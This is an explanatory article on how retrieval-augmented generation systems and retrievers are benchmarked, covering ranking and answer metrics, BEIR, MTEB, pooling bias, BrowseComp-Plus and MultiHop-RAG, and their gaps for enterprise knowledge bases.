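# Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation: Current Benchmarks and What They Miss About Enterprise Knowledge Bases

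## How a retrieval-augmented system works and how it is scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine fetches documents from a collection, and a language model answers a question with those documents as part of its input. The technique exists because a model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, and because some knowledge, such as a client's files, was never in the training data. Further training can add such knowledge, but it requires access to the model's internal weights and often makes the model somewhat worse at what it could do before. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Peking University, calls RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge from outside its training.

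Companies use RAG to answer questions from their own wikis, tickets, contracts and e-mail. To choose between RAG systems, companies and the researchers who build the systems rely on benchmarks, which are sets of questions about a fixed collection of documents, with the correct answers, the correct documents, or both recorded. Benchmark scores can measure different stages of the process, so this section describes the process first.

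### From documents to an answer

Suppose an office manager asks which firm took over the cleaning from Kessler and when the new firm's contract ends. A memo names the new firm, Ortiz. The contract with Ortiz gives the end date, 30 June 2027, but doesn't mention Kessler. A question like this, which needs evidence from two or more documents, is called a multi-hop question.

The corpus is the collection of documents that the system searches. Before any questions arrive, a program cuts each document into chunks, which are short pieces stored and retrieved separately. *MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024) used chunks of 256 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Cutting at a fixed length is fast and predictable, but it can separate related information. For example, the chunk of the Ortiz contract that holds the end date may not contain the name Ortiz. The program then builds an index of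 the chunks. When a question arrives, a retriever scores the chunks against it and returns the best k of them. The system puts these chunks, the question and usually some instructions into the model's input, and the model writes the answer. Tang and Yang gave the model six chunks, to stay within 2,048 tokens. Today's models accept far more text than that, but most systems still limit how many chunks they pass to the model, and chunks ranked below the cutoff never reach it.

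Keyword retrieval ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. The standard formula, BM25, needs no trained model. It gives rare words more weight than common ones, gives each repeat of a word less credit than the last, and corrects for chunk length. Keyword retrieval works well for names, ticket numbers and code. It fails on paraphrase, so a search for "cleaning contract" can miss a "janitorial services agreement".

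Dense retrieval handles that case better. An embedding model turns every chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers) and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The retriever returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. This method is less precise about particulars. The old contract with Kessler and the new one with Ortiz may have nearly the same text, and so nearly the same vector. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the lists, for instance by giving each chunk 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and adding up the points.

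In all of these, the designer has fixed the steps in advance. In agentic retrieval, a language model searches in several steps and chooses each search based on the last result. It might search for Kessler's replacement, find the memo, and only then search for the Ortiz contract, which nobody could have known to search for before seeing the memo. Repeated searching is slow, however. Tang and colleagues cite timings for Adaptive-RAG, a system that sorts questions by difficulty. It took 0.35 seconds per question with no retrieval, 3.08 with one search and 27.18 with several rounds. On questions that needed only one search, forcing several rounds took about nine times as long and made the answers slightly worse.

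### Scoring the ranked list

An evaluator can score such a system at two points: on the ranked list that comes out of the retriever, or on the answer that comes out of the model. Scoring the list requires gold documents, the documents that the benchmark marks as needed to answer a question. For the cleaning question these are the memo and the Ortiz contract. Say the retriever returns five results, here whole documents for simplicity:

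| Rank | Result | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old contract with Kessler | no |
| 2 | Memo: Ortiz replaces Kessler | yes |
| 3 | Complaint about Kessler's work | no |
| 4 | Kitchen cleaning rota | no |
| 5 | Contract with Ortiz | yes |

Four metrics are common, and the formulas here follow *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the field. Recall@k is the share of the gold documents found among the first k results:

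Recall@k = (gold documents in the first k results) / (all gold documents)

Recall@3 for this list is 1/2 = 0.5, and Recall@5 is 2/2 = 1. Order within the first k does not affect recall. If a question has twenty gold documents, no system can score above 0.5 on Recall@10.

Reciprocal rank depends on the first gold document alone:

RR = 1 / (rank of the first gold document)

Here the reciprocal rank is 1/2 = 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the Ortiz contract were missing, so it is a poor measure for questions that need two documents. The average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR.

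Average precision takes every gold document into account. Precision@i is the share of the first i results that are gold. One works it out at each rank i that holds a gold document, adds up the values, and divides by the number of gold documents, so that a gold document missing from the list contributes zero:

AP = (sum of Precision@i over the ranks i that hold gold documents) / (all gold documents)

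Precision is 1/2 at the memo (rank 2) and 2/5 at the contract (rank 5), so AP = (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45. Averaging AP over questions gives mean average precision, or MAP.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) allows for grades of relevance, say from 0 for useless to 4 for perfect, and discounts each result by its position:

DCG@k = sum over ranks i = 1 to k of (2^rel(i) − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible ordering)

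With grades of only 0 and 1, a gold document at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the score. The gold documents in this list are at ranks 2 and 5, so the total is 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂6 = 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018. The best ordering would put them at ranks 1 and 2, for a total of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so nDCG@5 is 1.018/1.631 = 0.62. Moving the Ortiz contract from rank 5 to rank 3 would raise nDCG@5 to 0.69 and average precision to 0.58, but Recall@5 and reciprocal rank would not change.

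Researchers commonly report Recall@k for the first, broad search and the other three for the final ordering, according to *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022). Papers define these metrics differently, so readers have to check the definitions before comparing figures across papers. In *UniRank* (2026), a paper on reordering search results, "Recall@k" counts a question as a full success if at least one relevant result is in the first k. By that definition, the list above has a Recall@3 of 1, not 0.5. Tang and Yang define "Hit@K" as the fraction of the evidence found, which is what most people mean by recall.

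The gold labels also depend on who assigns them, because relevance is a matter of opinion. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* gives 60% as a commonly cited figure for the overlap between two people's judgments of the same documents for the same query. A system's score can change considerably with the choice of judge, but the order of the systems usually changes little. Rankings based on different judges' labels usually correlate above 0.9 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order. A clear gap between two systems on the same well-built benchmark is therefore more reliable than either system's score.

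Reciprocal rank, average precision and nDCG also fit RAG poorly because they assume a person who reads from the top of the list and may stop before the end, whereas a language model receives all k results at once. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six models one passage that contained the answer and four that did not. The four were harmless in one condition and strong distractors in the other, meaning passages that on their own would usually lead the model to answer when it should have declined. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the strong distractors (for Qwen 7B, 78.7% against 87.8%), although the traditional ranking metrics give both conditions the same score. These were open models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may lose less. But company files are full of such passages, such as the old Kessler contract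 at rank 1, which gives the wrong end date.

### Scoring the answer

For short answers the two standard measures come from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers, once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are gone. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

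Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. When a question has several references, the highest score is used. In an example from SQuAD, the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the answer is "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0, precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 (articles are ignored) and F1 is 0.67. Human answers in SQuAD scored only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, mostly because people included or left out inessential words.

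F1 can also score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference answer to the cleaning question is "Ortiz, 30 June 2027", the wrong answer "Ortiz, 30 June 2026" matches three of the four words and gets an F1 of 0.75. The answer "Ortiz took over, and its contract runs until 30 June 2027" is correct but gets only 0.53, because just four of its eleven words are in the reference. Word overlap is tolerable for trivia but bad for dates and amounts, which is one reason many newer benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers.

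A wrong final answer can arise because the retriever missed the evidence or because the model had the evidence and misused it. The usual way to tell these apart is the oracle setting, in which the model receives exactly the gold evidence, so retrieval cannot fail. Tang and Yang compared the two conditions on six models, all now long out of date. GPT-4 rose from 56% correct with retrieved chunks to 89% with gold ones, so most of its errors came from what the retriever supplied. Llama-2-70B rose only from 28% to 32%, so better retrieval would have helped it little.

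The comparison is only rough, because the run with retrieved chunks included 301 unanswerable questions that the oracle run left out. The answers to these questions are not in the corpus, and the right response is to say so. The oracle setting also removes distractors, which Trappolini and colleagues showed lower accuracy even when the right passage is present. The gap between the runs therefore reflects both missing evidence and distractors.

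A correct answer does not prove that the model used the evidence, since it may have already known the answer. Tang and colleagues recommend a third run, with no documents. A correct answer can be credited to retrieval only if the model fails without the evidence and the evidence changes its answer. This check matters most for benchmarks built on Wikipedia, which overlaps heavily with the training data of most models. The problem should be much smaller for private company records.

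### What company knowledge is said to add

These measures are only as informative as the documents and questions behind them. In *OrgForge*, a paper that presents a simulator for producing artificial company records, Flynt (2026) argues that RAG benchmarks typically test either retrieval in isolation or question answering on "static Wikipedia-style passages", and that neither kind captures three properties of a real company's knowledge.

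A cross-system reference is a link, stated or implied, between records held in different applications. For example, a developer writes in a chat channel that the login page has "the same problem as the ticket Dana opened on Tuesday". The message is of little use without the ticket, but the ticket is in another program and the message does not give its number. A search that only compares texts with the question may well find one and miss the other.

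Companies also have evolving facts, whose correct values depend on the date because later records replace earlier ones. Suppose a travel policy allows $50 a day for meals, then an e-mail in July raises this to $65 and nobody edits the policy page. The correct answer is $50 for a trip in June and $65 for a trip in August. A benchmark that labels documents by topic alone will count both the policy page and the e-mail as relevant. An answer of $50 for August would even be grounded, in the sense that a retrieved text supports it.

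The remaining property is the multi-artifact incident, an event whose full account exists only across several kinds of artifact. An artifact is any single workplace record, such as a chat thread, ticket, e-mail, wiki page or invoice. Flynt gives the example of a customer's invoice with a $200 credit on it. The invoice doesn't give the reason for the credit. The engineers' report on an outage gives the cause but doesn't mention the credit, and an e-mail from the customer shows that the outage affected them. Nobody can explain the credit from any one of these records.

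The properties overlap, but they can occur separately. Answering the cleaning question may require going from a mail program to a contract archive even if there has been no incident, and the meal allowance can change within a single wiki.

Flynt bases the argument on how existing collections are made, not on a measured fall in scores, and leaves scored benchmarks to a companion paper. Flynt also created a simulator for company records, and so has an obvious interest in finding the alternatives lacking. Tang and colleagues independently support part of the argument. They examined the six question sets on which researchers test nearly all agentic systems, including HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They found that the evidence for each question is only a sentence or two, and that the corpus is public and older than the models being tested. The corpus also never changes, so nothing tests whether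 a system can keep its index current. These findings agree with Flynt about evolving facts and, more loosely, about scattered evidence, but they do not address references between applications. Tang and colleagues add that benchmarks with private or changing collections exist, though they are small.

The complaint also applies to some benchmarks more than others. Flynt lists MultiHop-RAG among the resources that fall short, because its news articles have no organizational structure. Yet each of its answerable questions draws on two to four pieces of evidence, and some ask about the order of events, which at least partly addresses the complaint. Each benchmark therefore has to be checked for two things. The first is whether it has questions that a system cannot answer without following a link between applications, picking the version valid on a given date, or combining several kinds of record.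 The second is whether such questions change how systems rank. If the systems that do best on encyclopedia articles also do best on invoices and chat threads, the old benchmarks would still be a sound guide to which system to choose, even if their scores were far too high.

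## BEIR and MTEB: scoring retrieval alone

The retriever is the easiest part of a RAG system to test, because the evaluator doesn't have to grade any answers. The test only needs a test collection, which consists of a corpus, a set of queries, and labels that record which documents are relevant to each query. As Tateno (2026) recounts in *HAKARI-Bench*, this format became standard through TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organized by the US standards agency NIST. Once the labels exist, anyone can score a new retriever on the same queries without reading any documents.

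*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) converts 18 existing English collections to one such format. They cover nine kinds of task, including question answering, fact checking, finding duplicate questions and predicting which papers a paper will cite. The smallest corpus has about 3,600 documents and the largest almost 15 million. The number of documents labelled relevant to each query also varies widely. Natural Questions, which draws on Wikipedia, averages 1.2, while TREC-COVID, which covers coronavirus research, averages 493.5. The main metric is nDCG@10, because some of the collections have graded labels.

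BEIR tests retrievers "zero-shot", meaning on kinds of text they were not trained on. Most companies use retrievers this way, since they don't have thousands of labeled questions about their own files. But each BEIR corpus is a fixed set of one kind of text, such as tweets, encyclopedia articles or abstracts, so BEIR has no links between applications, no facts that change and no incidents recorded in several kinds of document. HotpotQA comes closest, because answering each question requires two Wikipedia passages.

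### From BM25's lead to the 2026 leaderboards

BEIR became known for showing that dense retrievers did worse than BM25 on unfamiliar text. On MS MARCO, the web-search collection that most of the tested models were trained on, the dense model TAS-B scored 0.408 and BM25 scored 0.228. On the other 18 collections, the dense models TAS-B, ANCE and DPR averaged 2.8%, 7.4% and 47.7% below BM25. Results varied widely between collections. TAS-B beat BM25 on Natural Questions (0.463 to 0.329) but lost on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments (0.162 to 0.367). The best system searched with BM25, then reordered the top 100 results with a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each result. It beat BM25 by 11%, but took 450 milliseconds per query on a GPU, while BM25 took 20 on a CPU.

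A year later, Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) included 15 English retrieval sets from BEIR in *MTEB*, a much larger benchmark for embedding models with 58 datasets and eight task types, such as classification and clustering. The model with the best overall English average, ST5-XXL, scored 42.24 on retrieval (nDCG@10 multiplied by 100), while the best retriever scored 50.25. BM25's 2021 scores on the same 15 sets average 41.7, so ST5-XXL was hardly better at retrieval than a keyword formula. The relevant score for choosing a retriever is therefore the retrieval average, not the overall one.

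Dense models have since come to score much higher on these sets. By November 2024 the top retrieval average was 62.65, for NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *ICLERB* (2024). That model has 7.8 billion parameters, but much smaller ones now come close. *UIBK-Embedding* (Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt, 2026) reports 59.79 for a model of 179 million parameters that combines a vector for the whole text with a vector for each token. Of the 156 models with complete results, all those that score higher have at least 1.5 billion parameters. DenseOn, a purely dense model of 149 million parameters, averages 56.20, but its 28.4 on Touché-2020 is below the 36.7 that BM25 scored in 2021.

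The leaderboard has also changed. MTEB's second English version has 41 datasets in seven task types, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), and some of its retrieval corpora are smaller than the originals. The project now also has RTEB, a set of 30 retrieval tasks in 22 languages that covers law, finance, code and healthcare. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its Nemotron-3-Embed-8B led the multilingual RTEB ranking on July 16, with a score of 78.46 on 16 public tasks. That score can't be compared with the BEIR averages because the datasets are different.

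Leaderboards also give little information about speed. Velev and Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, ran 33 retrievers on seven collections with the settings an ordinary user would find in each model's documentation. NV-Embed-v2 scored highest on four of the seven but was slow. SPLADE-v3, which uses a keyword-style index with learned word weights, scored nearly as well with much lower latency.

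### Missing labels and pooling

All these scores depend on labels that are far from complete. TREC-COVID has 171,332 papers and 50 queries, which makes about 8.6 million query-paper pairs. At 30 seconds a pair, judging them all would take more than 71,000 hours. The usual remedy is pooling. Several retrieval systems run each query, judges read only the top results from each system, and every document outside this pool counts as irrelevant.

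Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, and two keyword systems each add their top three results for a question to a pool for judging. The first returns documents A, B and C, and the second returns A, C and D. The pool therefore has four documents, and judges mark A and B as relevant. Later a dense retriever returns E, A and F. E answers the question in different words, but nobody judged it because neither keyword system returned it.

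| System | Top three | nDCG@3 with the pooled labels | nDCG@3 once E is labeled relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First keyword system | A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Dense retriever | E, A, F | 0.39 | 0.77 |

With the pooled labels, the keyword system looks perfect and the dense one poor. One more label makes them equal.

Thakur and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Among the top ten results on TREC-COVID, judges had never seen 6.4% of BM25's documents, 14.4% of ANCE's and 31.8% of TAS-B's. They then judged 980 missing pairs without knowing which system had returned them. BM25 rose only from 0.656 to 0.668, but ANCE rose from 0.654 to 0.735, well ahead of BM25. TREC-COVID's pool came from many systems, so the effect may well be stronger in collections with narrower pools. In BioASQ and Signal-1M, keyword matching supplied most of the candidates for labeling, and BM25 beat every dense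 model on both. Part of BM25's well-known lead therefore came from how people made the labels.

Missing relevance labels are a bigger problem than disagreement between judges, which rarely changes the order of systems much. Missing labels penalize the systems that differ most from those whose results were pooled for labeling, so a new kind of retriever can rank lower for that reason alone.

Language models can now label far more query-document pairs than people can. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), the search company ZeroEntropy used three language models to relabel 28 MTEB retrieval sets with graded scores. Graded labels are a sensible idea, because yes-or-no labels give a perfect answer and a loosely related page the same credit. But ZeroEntropy's own embedding model ranked first under the new labels, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

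### Models tuned to the public sets

The BEIR collections have been public for years, and developers now routinely train on the questions that several of them provide for that purpose. Abdallah and colleagues trained on questions from MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FEVER and FiQA, and added text from the same sites or kinds of source as four more BEIR sets. This was legitimate, since they removed BEIR's test questions, but the model had still been trained on material closely related to nine of the 15 sets, so its average can't be read as a zero-shot score. NVIDIA's training list for Nemotron also includes Natural Questions and HotpotQA, as well as examples that language models wrote from BRIGHT, a newer and harder benchmark.

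Abdallah and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much overlap with training data matters. On ordinary BEIR, their model leads LateOn, its closest rival of similar size, by an average of 2.57 points and wins on all 15 datasets. On a version with the overlap removed, its average lead is 1.19 points and it wins on eight of 12. Overlap therefore doesn't explain the whole lead, but a gap of a point or two between leaderboard entries is weak evidence that one of them will do better on unfamiliar files.

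RTEB was meant to deal with this problem. At launch, it combined public datasets with private ones that only MTEB's maintainers could see, so that a model tuned to the public sets would score lower on the private ones (InfoQ, 2025). According to a notice on MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page, the project has temporarily removed the private column. A change to MTEB's code computes the ranking from public tasks alone, so for now the ranking lacks its main protection against tuning.

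### Do better rankings bring better answers?

Newer collections have harder questions. BRIGHT has 1,384 queries, from fields such as economics, mathematics and coding, that take some reasoning to match to the right document (*QReason*, 2026). A coding question, for example, may need a page that covers the same underlying logic but shares few words with the question. For the part based on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, annotators followed the links in good answers and marked passages from the linked pages as relevant (*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, 2026). They then used Google to find pages on the same topic that didn't help answer the question. *CRE-T1 Preview Technical Report* (2026) notes that some models that lead on MTEB score much lower on BRIGHT.

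BRIGHT's labels still measure only retrieval. BrowseComp-Plus has both document labels and reference answers, so it can show whether better retrieval leads to better answers. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI had made deliberately hard to answer by browsing the web. A typical question asks for a person or thing that fits several obscure clues. OpenAI's o3 model searched for web pages that supported each clue, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking and completing the evidence. Of the original questions, 830 survived. To make the search difficult, the team split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran these through Google and added the results to the corpus, which has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents that hold needed evidence. (The paper uses "gold" only for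 those that contain the final answer.)

The team gave five retrievers the full question as a query and scored the rankings. It then connected each retriever to two language models that could run their own searches.

| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Correct answers, Qwen3-32B | Correct answers, Search-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.6 | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 8.0 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 14.0 | 7.8% | 9.4% |
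| ReasonIR-8B | 16.8 | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 20.3 | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The retrievers rank in the same order in all three columns, apart from a virtual tie in the last. This is good evidence that a retrieval score can pick the better retriever, at least when the scores and the answers come from the same collection. The size of the gap between retrieval scores is a much worse guide to how much the answers will improve. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores almost 13 times as high as BM25, but switching from BM25 to it raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 55.9% to 70.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 14.6% to 35.4%.

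GPT-5 did well with BM25 because it rewrote its queries. BM25 found 1.2% of the evidence in its top five results when the whole question was the query, but GPT-5 ran about 23 BM25 searches per question and found 61.7%. A test with one query per question can therefore badly underrate a retriever that an agent will use. The choice of language model also mattered more than the choice of retriever here, since GPT-5 with BM25 easily beat GPT-4.1 with the best retriever.

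Accuracy also depends on what the system does with the results. The models normally received only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% with the same retriever. It reached 93.5% when given all the labeled evidence directly, so most of its errors came from evidence that it had not retrieved or had received only in part. Distractors like those of Trappolini and colleagues have the opposite effect, lowering accuracy without changing the ranking scores.

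These results date from August 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so the accuracy figures are most useful for comparing retrievers. The collection is still in use. *CORE* (2026), from November, uses all 830 questions, and also a version that runs BrowseComp-Plus questions against a web corpus of 553 million documents. Chen and colleagues had also tried a larger corpus. When they added millions of unlabeled web pages, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's nDCG@10 fell from 20.3 to 16.4. Some of those pages may have been useful despite being unlabeled, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, so the extra pages didn't make up for the evidence they displaced.

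### What a company can take from a retrieval score

A company can use these leaderboards to decide which three or four retrievers to try first, but the gaps between their scores may not carry over to its own documents. In NVIDIA's own tests, Nemotron-3-Embed-8B beat an older NVIDIA model by 16.5 points on the public RTEB tasks but by only 8.1 on text extracted from scanned-style document pages.

The next step is to test models on the company's own files, and this test can be fairly small. Tateno shrank many public collections and found that the overall ranking of models on the small versions closely matched the official MTEB and BEIR rankings, with rank correlations above 0.97. NanoBEIR, an earlier set of shrunken collections, has about 50 queries and at most 10,000 documents per collection. But these rankings average over many collections, so a company with a single set of 50 questions should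 expect noisier results.

Even a careful test of this kind leaves out much of what determines whether an answer is right. If a question needs two documents, a retriever that ranks one of them first and misses the other gets an nDCG@10 of 0.61, even though its results don't contain enough information to answer the question. A retriever that finds both, at ranks 5 and 6, gets only 0.46. Recall@10 would catch this failure, but only if the labels include every document the answer needs.

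Relevance labels also don't record whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer the question. A paper can be relevant to a TREC-COVID query without answering it, and a retriever that returned ten such papers would still score high. Ordinary labels don't have dates either, so a retriever that ranks the outdated meal allowance first can still get full credit.

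## MultiHop-RAG: questions that need several news articles

MultiHop-RAG (Tang and Yang, 2024) has a reference answer for every question. For each answerable question, it also lists the supporting facts from different news articles, so researchers can score both retrieval and answers on the same questions.

Multi-hop questions predate MultiHop-RAG. *GRADE* (Lee, Kwon and Jin, 2025) describes the two best-known earlier sets. For HotpotQA (2018), crowdworkers wrote questions from pairs of Wikipedia articles, and most take two steps to answer. MuSiQue (2022) joins simple questions into chains of two to four steps and adds distractor passages that resemble the right ones. Tang and Yang objected that HotpotQA and similar sets mainly test reasoning and put little weight on finding the evidence in a large collection. To avoid Wikipedia text that models had already seen, they chose news too recent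 to be in the training data of several models then in use.

### From articles to questions

They downloaded English-language articles published between September 26 and December 26, 2023, and discarded any shorter than 1,024 tokens. The final corpus has 609 articles, of which 211 are about sports, 172 about technology and only 10 about health. The questions come from a mostly automatic process:

1. A small language model picks out factual sentences to serve as evidence. Articles stay in the corpus only if their evidence may share keywords with another article's.
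2. GPT-4 rewrites each sentence as a "claim" that makes sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns, and labels it with an entity and a topic. A separate program checks that the claim matches the original.
3. Claims with the same entity or topic, called the bridge, go into sets of two to four.
4. GPT-4 writes a question and answer from each set, and names the news outlets in the question.
5. GPT-4 checks every question against four criteria, for example that it uses all the evidence and has a one-word or one-entity answer. Tang and Yang also read a sample and judged it highly accurate, but give no figure.

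One MultiHop-RAG example combines claims from two news articles. *Fortune* reports that home prices had boomed for years before the Federal Reserve raised interest rates aggressively to fight inflation, and *The Sydney Morning Herald* reports that the Fed will base its next decisions on incoming economic data. GPT-4 labeled both claims with the entity "Federal Reserve", which serves as the bridge between them. The question asks whether the *Fortune* article suggests that the Fed's rate increases respond to past conditions such as booming home prices, while the *Herald* article indicates that future decisions will depend on incoming data. The answer is yes. The question contains both claims almost in full, so the system only has to confirm two statements.

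The 2,556 questions fall into four types. The examples here are shortened.

| Type | Questions | Usual answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 816 | The bridge entity | Which platform links articles on AI voice cloning, "reaction" videos and young people's overnight phone use? (YouTube) |
| Comparison | 856 | Yes or no | Did CNBC and *The Age* report decreases in Nike's net income and the 10-year Treasury yield? (Yes) |
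| Temporal | 583 | Yes, no, before or after | Did Yardbarker report that the Chicago Bears' defense had improved after Sporting News highlighted its sack of Joshua Dobbs? (Yes) |
| Null | 301 | Insufficient information | What are the first letters of the TomTom CEO's last name, according to Bloomberg, and of its headquarters city, according to Reuters? |

Of the 2,255 answerable questions, 1,078 need two pieces of evidence, 779 need three and 398 need four.

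### Finding every piece

In the original retrieval experiment, Tang and Yang tested eight embedding models, with and without a reranker that reordered the top 20 chunks. The best combination had a Hits@10 of 0.7467 and a Hits@4 of 0.6625. Hits@k is their name for recall, so this combination missed about a quarter of the evidence in its top ten results and about a third in its top four.

Retrieving all the evidence for a question is harder than retrieving one piece. If each piece has the same chance p of appearing in the top ten, independently of the others, the chance of finding all n pieces is pⁿ. For three pieces and p = 0.7467, that is 0.7467³ ≈ 0.42.

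| Pieces needed | Questions | All found if p = 0.7467 | All found if p = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,078 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 779 | 42% | 59% |
| 4 | 398 | 31% | 50% |
| Average over all answerable questions | 2,255 | 47% | 63% |

The independence assumption is not exact. For some questions, every piece is easy to find because all the articles contain the same rare name, so complete sets are more common than the table shows. At the other extreme, a system that found exactly three of the four pieces for every four-piece question would have a recall of 75% on those questions but never find a complete set. A benchmark for multi-hop questions should therefore also report how often a system finds all the evidence.

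The p of 0.84 comes from *SpectRAG* (Sahinoglu, Kazangirler and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Recall@10 of 84.0% for its system, the highest of the five compared. The system links chunks that share entities, wording or a place in the same document, and follows these links from the first search results.

Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025) took a different approach in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They had a language model split each question into simpler ones, searched for each and reranked the combined results. They report a Hits@10 of 0.872 and a Hits@4 of 0.763. It's hard to know how much of this is progress, since they describe a hit as finding at least one piece of evidence, which is easier than finding all of it. Their baseline scored 0.781 on Hits@10, while Tang and Yang got 0.672 with the same embedding model, so the two setups clearly differ in more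 than the new method. Splitting and reranking also slowed retrieval from 0.03 to 18.9 seconds per question.

### Right answers from part of the evidence

In the original answer experiment, GPT-4 did much better when given the gold evidence, which suggested that better retrieval would greatly improve answers. Google's PaLM also improved a lot (47% to 74%), but Claude 2.1 improved only slightly (52% to 56%).

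Newer systems do better with much smaller models. Sahinoglu and colleagues got 71.2% exact match with GPT-4o mini. *Interact-RAG* (2025) reports 81.4% for an 8-billion-parameter agent that can combine keyword search, dense search and filters as it goes, compared with 63.4% for standard RAG with a model of the same size. Neither result measures what a frontier model could do today.

The results by question type raise doubts about what these scores measure. For SpectRAG they were:

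| Type | Recall@5 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 53.7% | 95.1% |
| Temporal | 69.5% | 43.9% |
| Comparison | 72.0% | 62.7% |

The system found the least evidence for inference questions and answered them best by far. The model usually saw 10 to 15 chunks rather than only the top five, but the extra chunks are unlikely to explain a score of 95%. The YouTube question suggests instead that the model may not need all the evidence. Any one of that question's three articles gives away the answer, and many people could guess it without reading any of them. Sahinoglu and colleagues themselves write that answers can often be recovered from partial evidence.

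This also weakens the link between retrieval quality and answer accuracy. LightRAG, which searches a graph of entities extracted from the articles by a language model, had the lowest Recall@10 of the five systems, at 61.8%. It still answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, only 0.7 points behind SpectRAG. Recall may understate what LightRAG passes to the model, since LightRAG retrieves entities and relations as well as text. On BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, better retrievers almost always led to more accurate answers.

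Some correct answers may also be guesses. Comparison and temporal questions make up 64% of the answerable questions, and most have only two plausible answers, so random guessing would get about half of those right. SpectRAG's 43.9% on temporal questions is lower than that, perhaps because a system can also reply that the information is insufficient. Testing systems with no documents would show how many questions they can answer correctly without retrieval. This test matters more now than in 2024 because newer models may well have been trained on these articles.

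### What the null and temporal questions test

GPT-4 wrote the null questions about entities outside the list of bridge entities and attributed the information to fictional news sources. A system can often recognize such a question because nothing it retrieves mentions the entity. Unanswerable questions at work tend to be harder to recognize. An employee might ask who approved the budget of a well-known project, and the search might return fifty documents about the project, none of which names the approver.

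Even so, searching more widely did worse on the null questions. In Sahinoglu and colleagues' tests, the model correctly refused 89.7% of them with plain dense retrieval, 83.1% with SpectRAG and 72.8% with LightRAG. They suggest that the graph search finds related but insufficient text, which makes the model less likely to refuse.

Papers also differ on whether to count null questions. *OMD-GraphRAG* (2026) excludes them on the grounds that a retriever always returns something and so can't be right or wrong. This choice can change which system scores higher. SpectRAG leads LightRAG 71.2% to 70.5% on all questions, but removing the null questions and reweighting the scores by type puts LightRAG ahead, 70.2% to 69.6%.

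The temporal questions are less relevant to company records than they look. In the Bears example, Sporting News published its report on November 27 and Yardbarker on November 30. A system needs both dates to confirm the order, but the second article doesn't make the first one wrong, because the sack still happened. An older record of a fact that has since changed would now be wrong.

A MultiHop-RAG-style question about the meal allowance would be whether the e-mail came after the policy page. A system could correctly answer "yes" and still give an employee the old amount. Some facts in the news corpus, such as bond yields, must have changed during those three months, but the benchmark doesn't label which articles are out of date, so it can't test whether a system recognizes that a fact has been replaced. GPT-4 was also instructed to include the outlet and the time in any question about whether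 reports agree, so the system doesn't have to work out which date matters.

### Are the questions realistic?

In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) quote the YouTube question in full and call it "overly specific and unnatural". They blame the practice of first finding documents that share an entity and then inventing a question to join them. The connection can then be weak, and a shallow search is enough for a high score. For their own benchmark, HERB, they wrote the questions first and then generated workplace records to answer them.

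Tang and Yang's examples support the critics, even though the critics had a rival benchmark to promote. One example asks which platform connects voice cloning, reaction videos and overnight phone use, a question people reading the news are unlikely to ask. Another pairs Nike's net income with the Treasury yield, which have little in common except that both fell.

Naming the outlets is also unrealistic and makes the task easier. A system that filters by outlet can discard most of the 609 articles before searching. The employee who wants to know why a customer received a $200 credit has no such help, and most of the work is discovering that the outage report matters. The wording of the questions may also make retrieval easier, because the instructions for inference, comparison and temporal questions give GPT-4 a set of keywords to use. This could be one reason combining BM25 with dense retrieval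 had the best Recall@5 in Sahinoglu and colleagues' comparison (68.0%, against 62.4% for dense retrieval alone).

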